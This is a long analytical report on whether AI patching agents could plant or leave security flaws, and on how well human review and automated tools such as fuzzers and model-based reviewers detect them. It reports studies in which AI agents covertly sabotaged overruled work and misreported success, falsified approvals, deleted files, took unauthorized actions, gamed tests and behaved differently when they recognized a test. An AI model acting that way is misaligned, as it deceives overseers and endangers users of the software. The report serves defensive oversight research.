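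In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated.

Anthropic thinks this behavior is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to attack anything. Patching agents may be a partial exception, because some build and run attacks to confirm a flaw before they repair it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also mentions a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions after the testers deliberately gave it internet access.

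noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* summarizes an inquiry by METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, into an incident at OpenAI in which AI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. About 1,200 agents that should have stayed isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorized message board, and 700 of them took part in the attack, apparently to find out how a test's scoring program worked. METR found that 7% of the transcripts it examined were spoofed, so it couldn't assume the records were accurate.

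### Secret changes in a simulated workplace

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) provides the evidence closest to deliberate sabotage of code. The researchers placed AI agents in a fictional research project meant to remove part of a model's ability to describe its own inner states. The agent had objected that the model would no longer be able to withdraw its consent, and the project's leader had overruled it. The researchers then recorded whether the agent did the work, refused or interfered.

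Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs and hid this in 11 of them. In one run it altered the work so that the planned change had no effect, then reported success. It disclosed this only when the project leader asked directly whether the run had used the approved files. Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model, secretly made one unauthorized backup. The other ten models hid nothing in 200 runs combined, although each sometimes blocked or changed the work openly. An operator can deal with open interference much more easily than hidden interference, because the agent has identified what needs checking.

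Lynch and colleagues searched for scenarios that would produce striking failures, partly by trying them on Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the 11 runs out of 20 don't show how often that model would sabotage real work. An agent is also unlikely to have a moral objection to fixing a routine memory bug. But 20 runs per model are too few to rule out fairly frequent sabotage. A model that sabotaged its work 14% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of completing 20 runs without any sabotage.

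In another simulation, Gemini worked as a security agent and read that an upcoming review might restrict its autonomy. It implemented unauthorized security procedures, falsely listed a colleague as the approver and deleted files. This is a single example, but the task was closer to a patching agent's work than the research project was.

### Cheating and strategic sabotage

Models sometimes cheat on their tasks, for example by writing code that returns the answers a test expects without solving the problem. Anthropic saw some cheating, known as reward hacking, while training Mythos Preview, as it had with earlier models. Even the more worrying behavior it saw in training, such as the model getting itself more access when it was blocked, was roughly aimed at solving the task.

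An agent that cheats gains nothing more from a flaw once its task is finished. A strategic saboteur would need a goal that extends beyond the task, and it would have to choose when to act. The two behaviors should produce different patterns across many patches. A cheating agent would leave flaws wherever the tests were weak, regardless of the program's importance, while a strategic saboteur would concentrate them in software worth breaking into.

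A gap that an agent knowingly leaves is just as dangerous to users whatever the motive. Cheating also resembles what Anthropic considers the most likely route to a vulnerability, in which the model gets around an obstacle and leaves a weakness behind. It may also spread to other behavior. Anthropic lists training that rewards a narrow fault as a possible source of misalignment, because the fault can then develop into different and possibly more dangerous ones. A low cheating rate is therefore mildly reassuring, but it can't rule out strategic sabotage, because a model with a long-term aim would have good reason not to cheat where someone might notice.

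### Models that recognize tests

A model may behave well in a test because it recognizes that it is being tested. Transformer reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was far better than earlier models at recognizing tests, which made it hard for researchers to tell whether it was aligned or behaving well only because it was being evaluated. Lynch and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers suppressed the model's internal signs of recognizing a test. In a scenario that gave it an opportunity for blackmail, it then did so about 7% of the time, up from zero.

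Anthropic replies that it doesn't rely only on artificial tests. Its assessment of Mythos Preview included records of real work inside the company, where all six dangers could probably have arisen. Anthropic also altered the model's internal activity to make tests seem more realistic, and saw no increase in the behavior it was worried about.

That is a good answer for misbehavior that happens fairly often. It is less convincing for a model that misbehaves only when it is confident it is not being tested or when it has a lot to gain. thezvi raises both possibilities and also argues that test recognition undermines the results most when a model really is dangerous.

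A model that recognizes a test may still behave badly. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that it might be in a test in 12 of its 20 runs, more than any other model Lynch and colleagues tried. It secretly sabotaged the work in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8. In the September assessment, Mythos 5 treated real systems as simulated, which seems to have made it easier to continue. Patching agents often work on isolated copies of software, so a model could easily mistake real work for an exercise.

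### Developers as their own assessors

Anthropic chose the tests, ran most of them and wrote the conclusions. An outside group, METR (2026), reviewed the report on Opus 4.6 with access to an unredacted version and agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible". But METR found several of the supporting claims weak and in need of more analysis and experiments. It would also have been less confident if Opus 4.6 hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

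A few weeks without an incident are only weak evidence against backdoors, which cause no incident until someone uses them. METR also couldn't have known about an incident in January 2026, when an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems during one of the misconfigured tests. Anthropic didn't discover this until August. It considers this the least worrying of the four cases because the model repeatedly tried to abandon the task, but the delay still weakens any argument that the company would have noticed.

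When METR reviewed a different part of Anthropic's February risk report, on AI systems that automate research, it did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. In April, Anthropic authorized its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, to request outside reviews of risk reports. According to thezvi, the trust did not request one for the August report. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* calls the transparency of the risk reports valuable but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

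Anthropic has disclosed some problems that reflect badly on it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company raised its February rating for a different risk after finding a gap in its safeguards. Anthropic said the discovery made other unknown problems more likely. Outside testers, including METR, have also found gaps in AI companies' internal monitoring. Anthropic has since agreed to give METR wide access to transcripts and staff for an independent investigation of the four incidents.

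### Rare triggers

A model could behave well in almost all situations and sabotage code only in unusual circumstances. If those circumstances came up in one task out of 100,000, 10,000 realistic tests would have about a 90% chance of missing them. Anthropic acknowledges that narrow behavior, such as a response planted by poisoning the training data, would be especially hard to catch.

It replies that the unusual circumstances would rarely coincide with a good opportunity to do serious damage. A model that misbehaved only in odd situations would also be unlikely to do so skillfully and consistently. This argument is fairly persuasive for faults that arise by accident, but an outsider who planted the behavior would have chosen the circumstances to match such an opportunity.

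Checking more real work makes a rare fault easier to find, if the search can detect it. After the fourth incident, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts, and found no other case as serious. Planted flaws would be harder to find because the transcript might show only that the agent read a bug report, edited a few lines and passed the tests. Somebody would have to examine the edited code.

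## What human reviewers catch

In every patching program described earlier, a person approves the edited code before it becomes official. Researchers have tested how well people do this by giving programmers code with known vulnerabilities and counting how many they find.

### Experiments with known flaws

In an experiment published in 2013, researchers hired 30 developers to check the security of a small web application by reading its code. The application had seven known vulnerabilities of three common types, and nobody found all seven. More experienced developers weren't necessarily more accurate. Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, so some of their apparent skill may have been a greater willingness to report problems.

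Reviewers of everyday changes are usually not told to look for security flaws. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021), Braz, Fregnan and colleagues asked 146 people recruited online to review about 140 lines of Java, without mentioning security. Of these reviewers, 105 had at least three years of professional experience. The researchers timed each review but describe no time limit.

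Eighty participants received a version with an SQL injection flaw, which lets text from a user become part of a database command. Of these, 52 (65%) found it. The other 66 received a version that accepted a number from the user without checking its range, so a negative number gave the user an unfair benefit. Only 14 (21%) found this flaw, which resembles the mistake in the kernel's incomplete XFS patch. Both flaws came from unchecked input, and participants could have found either one from the code on the screen, but SQL injection is a textbook example. About half of each group found an ordinary bug that the researchers had also planted, so the second group wasn't simply paying less attention.

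The researchers then told everyone who had missed the vulnerability that the code contained one and invited them to look again. Thirteen of the remaining 28 found the SQL injection, but only 7 of 52 found the unchecked number. Sixty people never found the vulnerability in their version.

*Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) tested what happens when reviewers know from the start that security matters. Its 150 participants were given a 160-line change with two vulnerabilities. The code wrote users' personal details to an error log and protected passwords with the outdated function MD5.

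| Instructions | Reviewers | Found the logging flaw | Found the use of MD5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None about security | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Look for security flaws | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| The same, with a 22-item checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| The same, with a 7-item checklist written for this change | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

A single instruction made a large difference, and the checklists added little or nothing. Several participants who didn't get the instruction said they had been thinking about other things, such as the code's structure. One had assumed that "some separate security assessment" would follow. That attitude is common. In 10 interviews and a survey of 182 practitioners, Braz and Bacchelli (2022) found that most developers don't immediately mention security when they describe how they review code.

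Reviewers who spent longer were more likely to find the logging flaw, and those who reported interruptions were less likely to. The researchers didn't control either factor, so careful reviewers may have taken more time. Years of professional experience made no clear difference.

Someone reviewing a security patch already knows it concerns security, so the 3% and 21% detection rates are probably too low for this kind of review. But the reviewer may check only whether the patch fixes the reported flaw, not whether it adds a new one. The rates for reviewers given an instruction, roughly 45% to 70%, are a better guide to what an attentive reviewer can do. However, every change in those reviews was flawed, and no matching false alarm rate for sound code has been published.

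### What reviewers missed in Chromium OS

*Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (Paul, Turzo and Bosu, 2021) compares 516 real code reviews in which reviewers caught a security defect with 374 in which reviewers missed one. The reviews come from Chromium OS, Google's open-source operating system for laptops. Because the researchers collected the two groups separately, these numbers don't give an overall detection rate.

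Reviewers did best with mistakes that are visible in a few lines of code. In this sample, they caught 71 of 75 failures to release a resource properly, but only 9 of 81 failures to check input and 3 of 65 cases in which the program used a resource after releasing it. A reviewer often has to run the code or understand much more of the program to spot the last two kinds. The incomplete fix to the image program is hard to catch for the same reason.

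The study's method probably exaggerates the contrast. The researchers found the caught defects by searching review comments for words such as "race" and "strcpy", and took the missed ones from the project's bug tracker. If reviewers used different words for some kinds of flaw, the study would undercount how often they caught those flaws.

Reviewers were more likely to miss a defect when a change was spread over more directories. They did better when they took longer, when they had done a larger share of the earlier reviews of the same file, and when they and the author had often reviewed each other's work. The number of reviewers made no significant difference. Surprisingly, people who had done more reviews overall missed more defects. The busiest reviewers may have had less time for each change, or their colleagues may have sent them the hardest ones.

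Reviewers were more likely to catch a defect in a change meant to fix a bug, which is the most encouraging result for security patches. Familiarity with the code also seems to help more than general experience, so a project's own maintainers would probably catch more than the participants in the online experiments, who were new to the code.

### Reviewing code that an AI wrote

Many programmers say they are more careful with code from an AI. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners for *Plausible Is Not Enough*, and 65% said they initially trust AI-written changes less than human ones. If doubts remained, 44% said they would block an AI-written change, compared with 19% for a human one.

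Reviewers' behavior is less clear. Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tracked the eye movements of 32 practitioners reviewing four short Python files, with up to 10 minutes for each. People had written all the code, but the researchers labeled some passages as AI-generated. Participants looked at the labeled passages longer, up to 60% longer for the more complex code. The distance their eyes jumped between points, which the researchers used to measure thoroughness, hardly changed. The files contained planted faults, but the researchers didn't score whether anyone found them.

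Rahman and colleagues describe a larger experiment in which Singh and colleagues asked 385 developers to decide whether to accept a proposed revision. The experiment varied the complexity of the code and whether the label named a human or an AI. The label had no clear effect, but developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. Requiring contributors to disclose AI use may therefore help with record-keeping without helping reviewers catch more flaws.

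Patching agents also explain their patches, usually fluently. A good explanation saves reviewers time, and without one they may not understand the patch at all. But an explanation can also influence where they look. In the eye-tracking study, 14 of the 32 participants used the prompt displayed above the labeled code to guide their review, either as a requirement to check against or as background. If a patch's description covers only the reported flaw, a reviewer who follows it might never consider the rest of the program.

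*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) provides better evidence that AI-written text can steer reviewers' attention. In its experiment, 29 professional developers reviewed programs with or without an AI-written review to start from. Those who had one concentrated on the places it flagged, and they found more minor problems but no more serious ones. Developers may still like such help. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (Aðalsteinsson, Magnússon and colleagues, 2025) found that developers at the Swedish company WirelessCar generally preferred reviews that an AI had started, although this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was.

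None of these experiments gave reviewers the same flawed code with both a convincing explanation and a poor one, so it is unclear how much fluency alone lowers the detection rate. The Anaconda maintainers at Fedora gave in to an agent's plausible but incorrect arguments, but they had already noticed that something was wrong.

### Why deliberate flaws would probably be harder to catch

The flaws in the Braz experiments imitated common mistakes, and nobody had tried to hide them. For the 2022 experiment, the researchers chose well-known types of flaw, and two security engineers who tried the task beforehand found both flaws. A saboteur could choose the type of flaw, its place in the code and the wording of the explanation to make the flaw harder for a reviewer to notice.

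A saboteur could evade review much more often just by choosing which type of flaw to insert. Suppose reviewers catch 65% of one type and 21% of another, as in the 2021 experiment, and honest mistakes are split evenly between the two. Reviewers would then catch 43% of honest mistakes, but only 21% of the flaws from a saboteur who always used the harder type to catch. That saboteur would have a 31% chance of getting five flawed patches past review without being caught, compared with 6% if the catch rate were 43%.

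A detection rate measured on accidental flaws is therefore probably an upper limit for deliberate ones, as long as the reviewers and the code are comparable. But participants in the experiments didn't know the code and had little at stake, so real maintainers might beat the measured rates even against a saboteur. A saboteur also needs the flaw to be useful, which may mean planting it in code that people read more carefully. In the Minnesota affair, maintainers rejected all three flawed patches, though three is too few to outweigh the argument that deliberate flaws are harder to catch.

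A fair test would directly compare how well reviewers catch accidental and deliberate flaws. Maintainers who had agreed to take part would review patches to a private copy of their own project, so no flawed patch could reach users. Some patches would contain flaws an agent had left by mistake, others would contain flaws a separate team had planted and tried to hide, and most would be sound. The maintainers would have their usual tools and time, and wouldn't know how many patches were bad. Researchers would record false alarms as well as catches. They could also give half the reviewers the agent's full explanation and the other half a one-line description.

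The researchers would need about 100 independent reviews of each of the two kinds of flawed patch to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 60% detection rate from a 40% one at the usual 5% significance threshold. If one patch in ten were flawed, that would mean 2,000 reviews, or 1,000 hours at half an hour each. At $150 an hour, the reviewers would cost $150,000, an eighth of what OpenAI spent on its run against the Linux kernel.

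### More patches than reviewers can read

Participants in these experiments had at most a few changes to review, while maintainers have a queue. In August 2026, the OpenSSL team told Infosecurity Magazine that messages to its security inbox had risen from about 9 a month to roughly 70. In May, Torvalds called the kernel's private security list "almost entirely unmanageable" because researchers using the same AI tools kept reporting the same bugs. In January, Daniel Stenberg, who leads the file-transfer tool curl, stopped paying for bug reports because the project was getting so many poor AI-generated ones. More of the reports are now correct, so maintainers can't simply dismiss them.

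Before anyone fixes a flaw, someone has to triage the report by deciding whether it is real, whether it is a duplicate and how urgent it is. Help Net Security's *What the AI patch gap means for enterprise security* describes the security company Tuskira's analysis of the flaws that Anthropic reported in spring 2026. Maintainers typically acknowledged a report within about five hours, but they received around 25 verified vulnerabilities a day and visibly repaired about 1.5.

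Patching agents can write the missing repairs, but somebody has to review those too. Reviewing OpenAI's 948 kernel patches at half an hour each would take one person about 12 weeks full-time. Many projects can't pay for that. Help Net Security's *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* notes that the Apache Software Foundation, which relies on volunteers and sponsors, took in about $2.4 million in 2024, less than 1% of the Linux Foundation's income.

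Even a company with a budget can struggle to keep up with review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a software firm whose technology chief had told engineers to double their output using AI. By April 2026 the firm was labeling about 90% of its proposed changes as AI-written. The number of changes had roughly tripled since early 2025, while the number of reviewers had grown by half. The share of changes reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a person fell from 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month but approved about twice as many without comment.

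The firm didn't have to reverse a larger share of its changes afterward. That is decent evidence against a sudden rise in obvious bugs, but little evidence either way about hidden weaknesses.

Reviewers may also relax as they get used to agents. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 11,429 reviews of AI-written changes by 400 people who had each done at least ten. The approval rate rose from 30% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 37% in the later half. Comments per review fell by 22% between the first tenth of each person's reviews and the last tenth. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the same months.

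Yu and colleagues think habit explains the increase in approvals better than justified trust does, mainly because the reviewers who began approving more also tended to comment less. But a reviewer who finds fewer mistakes would also approve more and comment less. The agents were updated during the period, and the researchers had no measure of whether the agents' code improved. A test with planted flaws, repeated over several months, could distinguish between the two explanations.

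These studies cover all kinds of changes, and many AI-written changes get even less attention. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) found in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* that most AI-written changes in a large GitHub dataset received no review, and that AI agents did much of the reviewing that took place. Security work seems to get more care. According to *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026), maintainers merged 61.5% of agents' security-related changes, compared with 77.3% of their other changes, and the security-related changes received more than twice as many comments. These differences could mean that reviewers were stricter or that the changes were worse.

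### Sign-off as a safeguard and as a formality

Many open-source developers consider human approval essential. Slashdot's *Fedora Approves AI-Assisted Contributions* reports that Fedora's policy lets AI assist reviewers but not be the sole or final judge of a contribution. A maintainer knows the project's history and can decide whether a change belongs in the project at all. People probably also miss different flaws than a model does, so a human reviewer may add more protection than a second model would.

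The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, argues that human oversight is not enough. People tend to accept what an automated system proposes, and they tire of constant requests for approval, so under time pressure they may not be able to intervene meaningfully. The institute was writing about people who supervise agents at work, but the silent approvals at He and colleagues' company suggest that code review can have the same problem.

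The experiments suggest keeping human reviewers but narrowing their job. Telling reviewers to look for security flaws takes almost no effort and sharply raised detection, but nobody has shown that it still works when they review a hundred patches a month. Reviewers also need time, and maintainers who can't read every patch carefully have to choose which ones to prioritize.

Suppose a maintainer has ten hours to review 100 patches, or six minutes each. If they instead spent half an hour on each of 20 patches picked at random, and caught 60% of the sabotage in those, they would catch only 12% of the sabotage overall. Quick reviews of all 100 would do better if they caught more than 12%. But if the maintainer could pick 20 patches that covered 80% of the places where sabotage would do serious harm, careful reading would catch 48% of the attempts across all such places. A saboteur might then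 target the other 80 patches, where a flaw would be worth less to them.

Concentrating review on a few patches helps only if maintainers know which code is most sensitive. They often do for security patches, because the original vulnerability report describes what an attacker could reach. He and colleagues recommend that companies decide in advance which changes may skip human review. Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and having someone else recheck a sample after a long run of approvals.

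### Who answers for the patch

Sign-off also settles who is responsible. Under Fedora's *AI-Assisted Contributions Policy* (Brooks, 2025), the contributor is "always the author" and is responsible for the whole contribution, however much of it an AI wrote. Contributors must also disclose significant use of AI.

The Linux kernel has a similar rule, which shipped with Linux 7.0, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached*. Each kernel patch carries a "Signed-off-by" line, in which the contributor certifies that they have the right to submit the code. The kernel documentation prohibits AI agents from adding that line and requires the person who adds it to review all the AI-generated code and take full responsibility for the contribution.

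These rules give contributors a reason to check an agent's work, but they can't make them good at it. In the coding sessions described in *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), only 2 of 14 participants caught security problems in AI-written code when the task hadn't mentioned them, one of them by asking the AI whether there was anything else to worry about. *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026) reports on 44 professional developers who completed security-related programming tasks with and without GitHub's Copilot assistant. They knew that the researchers would assess security, but nobody produced a fully secure program either way. Many didn't realize their programs had flaws, and a contributor can likewise sign for a flawed patch believing it is secure.

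The rules also assume that maintainers can identify the contributor. Fedora had had its policy for about seven months when the agent appeared in its bug tracker, but it still couldn't establish who was running the agent. Reviewers seem aware of this problem. In Rahman and colleagues' survey, 29% of respondents gave unclear ownership as a reason to pause review of an AI-written change, about twice the share who gave it for a human-written one.

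In the Help Net Security interview about Agentic Autofix, Oliveira said that GitHub shares responsibility with the customers who merge its fixes. Oliveira also said that each fix should come with evidence that it removes the weakness and doesn't break anything, and advised companies not to turn a backlog of alerts into a backlog of pull requests. Oliveira didn't say who would bear the cost if a bad fix got past both GitHub and the customer.

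Keeping the company behind an agent partly responsible for its patches matters for detecting sabotage. A contributor or customer sees only a few of the agent's patches and can't tell whether a gap in one is part of a pattern. The company can compare patches across projects, but it has less reason to do so if the person who signed each one takes all the blame.

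## What automated review catches, and which model should do the reviewing

Automated reviewers can check every patch, including those a maintainer has no time to read. They range from a single exploit test, which takes seconds, to language models that search a whole project for reasons to reject a change.

### Tests

The check that takes the least work is to run the exploit test again. The PatchBench results give a rough estimate of what this catches. Of the 213 patches that Codex wrote with GPT-5.6 Sol, 87 failed at least one check, but the original exploit test caught only six of those, or 7%, presumably because an agent keeps working until that test passes. Passing a test is weak evidence that the finished patch is sound if the author used that test as a target. False alarms should be rare, because a sound patch has to stop the exploit.

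A backdoor that activates only on a secret input can leave a program's existing features unchanged, so their regression tests still pass. Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli (*Not In My Git Yard*, 2026) argue that the automatic checks most projects run on each change can't detect backdoors such as a password hidden in the code. There seems to be no published detection rate for regression tests on planted flaws.

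### Fuzzing and before-and-after comparison

Fuzzers try many inputs, but they normally report only crashes and memory errors, and a backdoor can work without causing either. *ROSA* (2025) explains that ordinary fuzzers cannot recognize when an input has triggered a backdoor.

Kokkonis and colleagues built a tool called LILY that combines fuzzing with differential testing, which means running the old and new versions of a program on the same input and comparing what they do. LILY records system calls, the requests that a program makes to the operating system, for example to open a file or start another program. It works in three steps:

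1. LILY runs the new version on inputs saved from fuzzing earlier versions and records the set of system calls that each input produces. These sets count as normal.
2. It fuzzes the new version for ten minutes and picks out any input that produces a set not on the list.
3. It runs each of those inputs on the old version. If the old version makes the same calls, the change isn't responsible. Otherwise, LILY reports a possible backdoor and the changed lines involved.

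The researchers tested LILY on 13 open-source programs with planted backdoors, three of them copied from real incidents, and repeated each test 20 times. LILY caught the backdoor in 90% of runs on single changes and 83% of runs on whole releases. It raised false alarms in 0.2% of runs on sound changes and 4.3% of runs on sound releases. Two releases of one audio library accounted for 40 of the 43 false alarms on releases. Even when a release changed millions of lines, LILY's reports typically pointed to a dozen lines or fewer.

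Differential testing alone did much worse. When the researchers flagged every new set of system calls without checking whether it was also unusual for the new version, false alarms rose to 10% for single changes and 58% for releases. Legitimate updates also change what a program does, and comparing versions doesn't show which changes the developers intended. Security patches pose the same problem because they are meant to change how the program handles some inputs.

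LILY can detect a flaw only if the change makes the program do something new, so it wouldn't help with an incomplete fix. In the image program, a compressed 5,000-byte title causes an overflow both before and after the incomplete fix, and comparing the two versions shows no difference. The 90% detection rate therefore applies to added backdoors and not to old flaws that an agent leaves open. Still, a 0.2% false alarm rate would mean only about 20 flags in 10,000 sound patches, which makes the tool worth running even if it covers just one kind of sabotage. (A hardened version that resists tampering raises the rate to 2.5%.)

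### Static analysis

In *From Verdict to Diagnosis*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran CodeQL, GitHub's static analysis tool, on 21 flawed changes, using its extended set of security rules. CodeQL found none of the flaws and flagged one change for an unrelated reason. With a sample this small, a tool that catches 13% of such flaws would still miss all 21 about one time in 20.

Some of the flaws in this test were missing checks specific to the project, such as confirming that a record belonged to the user requesting it. General rules are unlikely to cover such checks. The researchers give no false alarm rate for CodeQL.

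### Language models that read the change

The same researchers tested language models on a larger set of 89 flawed and 50 sound changes from 44 projects. They took most of the flawed changes from the history of real security fixes. In some, they had removed a check that a fix had added. Others were incomplete fixes that closed one route to a flaw but left another open. The sound changes were the complete fixes.

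Their reviewing system, PRGuard, uses a language model to propose a specific vulnerability and then look for code elsewhere in the project that would confirm it. PRGuard blocks the change only if the evidence supports the proposed vulnerability. The researchers used 14 of the flawed changes to build the system, and PRGuard itself had discovered the flaws in 12 others. PRGuard blocked 43 of the remaining 63 (68%) with GPT-5.5 and 49 (78%) with DeepSeek v4-pro, an openly available Chinese model. It also blocked 5 of the 50 sound changes with GPT-5.5 and 4 with DeepSeek.

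The incomplete fixes most closely match the patches this report covers. PRGuard blocked 17 of the 26 with GPT-5.5 and 16 with DeepSeek. Of the 37 changes that removed an existing check, DeepSeek blocked 33 and GPT-5.5 blocked 26. Reviewers can see a removed check in the changed lines, but they can spot a check that was never there only by working out that the program needs it.

Catching a missing check often requires reading code outside the patch. In a separate test on 12 changes with a missing check, the researchers first showed the models only the changed lines. GPT-5.5 blocked one change, for the wrong reason, and DeepSeek blocked none. When the full system also gave them code from the rest of the project, GPT-5.5 blocked six and DeepSeek blocked five. A company that saves money by showing its reviewing model only the patch may get almost no protection against incomplete fixes.

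A reviewer can also block a bad patch without finding what is wrong with it. CodeRabbit, a widely used commercial reviewer, blocked 24 of 31 flawed changes but identified the real flaw in only 16. If the reviewer objects only to an unrelated problem, the author could fix that problem, resubmit, and get the real flaw merged, and a saboteur would remain undetected.

Chen and colleagues report that PRGuard with DeepSeek found 22 of the same 31 flaws. However, that set includes the 12 flaws PRGuard had discovered earlier with GPT-5.5, which probably favors PRGuard whichever model it uses. Of the other 19, PRGuard and CodeRabbit each found 12.

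PRGuard's detection rate was higher than the 60% assumed in the earlier calculation, but its false alarm rate was 8% to 10%, well above the assumed 2%. For 10,000 sound patches, that would mean 800 to 1,000 false alarms, which would take 400 to 500 hours to check at half an hour each. The estimate is rough, because 5 false alarms in 50 are compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 22%. Some of the false alarms may also have pointed to real flaws that the researchers didn't know about. Running PRGuard again on the same change could produce a different verdict, as happened in up to a quarter of cases in one comparison.

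Models also find some kinds of flaw much more easily than others. In *SEVRA-BENCH*, Melo, Fogliato and colleagues (2026) had eight models review about 1,000 changes that each undid a real security fix. The two strongest, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, correctly explained more than 80% of the flaws that let outside text become part of a command. Of the flaws in which a program uses memory after releasing it, Claude correctly explained 30% and GPT-5.5 explained 20%. Human reviewers of Chromium OS also had trouble with this kind of flaw, so adding a person to an AI review may help less with it than with other flaws.

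Those figures probably understate what the models can do. The researchers kept only flawed changes that at least one of two smaller models had missed, and their instructions to the reviewing models didn't mention security. In the human experiments, leaving security out of the instructions sharply reduced detection. The benchmark contains only flawed changes, so it can't show how often the models raise false alarms. The results also confirm that an author's description of a change can bias reviewing models, as it can bias people.

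### Backdoors in compiled programs

Users normally run a compiled program, which is source code translated into machine instructions. Someone could tamper with the compiled program without changing the source, so a reviewer would have to examine the machine instructions directly. The software company Quesma tested whether AI agents could do this.

In *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries*, Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues (2026) added backdoors to open-source network software, including a web server and a program for remote logins. They compiled the programs, removed the names that help people read them, and gave AI agents standard tools for turning machine instructions back into something like source code. In most tasks, the agent had to say whether a program had a backdoor and, if so, where the function containing it was. The researchers didn't try hard to hide the backdoors, and thought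 a skilled person could find them fairly easily.

Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?* gives results for 26 models on 33 tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro found the most backdoors, at 49% each. Gemini also reported backdoors in 17% of its attempts on clean programs. GPT-5.2 Codex, run at its highest effort setting, found 46% and raised no false alarms. At its normal setting it found only 9%, so an operator who lowers the effort setting may lose most of the benefit. With only 33 tasks, there can't have been many clean programs, so the lack of false alarms is weak evidence that they would be rare in practice.

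The false alarm rate across all the models first tested was 28%. Gemini 3 Pro described in detail how one server would run an attacker's commands, but the code it described didn't exist. Grabowski and colleagues think a practical tool would need a false alarm rate below 0.001%, since nearly all software is clean.

Some of the misses were errors of judgment. In one program, Claude Opus 4.6 found the function that would run an outsider's commands but assumed it was a normal feature and didn't check where the commands came from. An honest reviewer can dismiss a correct suspicion, so a wrong approval is weak evidence that the reviewer was helping a saboteur.

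All of these models are at least several months old, and newer ones may do better. The task is also harder than reviewing a patch, where the model can read both the source code and the diff.

The table collects the main results. It isn't a ranking, because each reviewer faced different flaws.

| Reviewer | Flaws in the test | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original exploit test | Codex's faulty patches in PatchBench | 7% | Not measured |
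| LILY | Backdoors added in a single change | 90% | 0.2% |
| LILY | Backdoors added in a release | 83% | 4.3% |
| CodeQL | Mixed real flaws | 0 of 21 | Not measured |
| PRGuard with GPT-5.5 | Incomplete fixes and removed checks | 68% | 10% |
| PRGuard with DeepSeek v4-pro | Incomplete fixes and removed checks | 78% | 8% |
| CodeRabbit | Incomplete fixes and newly discovered flaws | 77%, or 52% counting only correct explanations | 0 of 6 |
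| GPT-5.2 Codex, highest effort | Backdoors in compiled programs | 46% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Backdoors in compiled programs | 49% | 17% |

None of these tests used flaws that a capable AI had tried to hide. As with human reviewers, detection rates for deliberate sabotage would probably be lower.

### A weaker reviewer or an untrusted one

An operator choosing a model to review an agent's patches has to weigh ability against trust, because trusted models are usually weaker and may not understand a patch well enough to find a flaw. In Quesma's results for Anthropic models of the same generation, the smallest, Claude Haiku 4.5, found 11% of the backdoors, the mid-sized Sonnet 4.5 found 26%, and the largest, Opus 4.5, found 37%. If an agent planted five backdoors and the reviewer's chances of catching each one were independent, a reviewer as good as Haiku would have a 44% chance of catching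 at least one, compared with 90% for one as good as Opus.

A weaker reviewer may also object to good code. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 wrote solutions to 116 programming problems, then reviewed their own and each other's. The reviewer couldn't run the code and had to return either the original program or a corrected one.

| Author | Correct without review | After review by Claude | After review by GPT-5.5 |
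|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

GPT-5.5 was the weaker programmer on these problems, and its reviews made Claude's work worse. It repaired 3 of Claude's 10 faulty programs, as many as Claude did when reviewing itself, but it broke 13 of the 106 correct ones, while Claude broke 3. This suggests letting a weak reviewer flag patches but not rewrite them, so that its mistakes waste some of people's time but don't damage correct code. These were short competition problems with ordinary errors, so the result may not apply to security patches in large projects.

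In experiments with deliberately flawed AI-written code, combining a trusted reviewer with limited human auditing made successful sabotage much less common but didn't eliminate it.

An untrusted reviewer is more likely to understand the patch. If it is a copy of the author, however, it may have the same blind spots, and it may also have the same aims. How much this matters depends on why the author left the flaw:

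- If the author made an honest mistake, a copy has no reason to hide it but may well repeat the mistake.
- If an outsider misled the author with a false bug report, a copy that reviews the code without reading the report isn't exposed to the same text. It could be a good reviewer.
- If someone poisoned the author's training data, a copy has the same hidden behavior.
- If the author is misaligned, a copy might recognize the flaw and approve the patch anyway.

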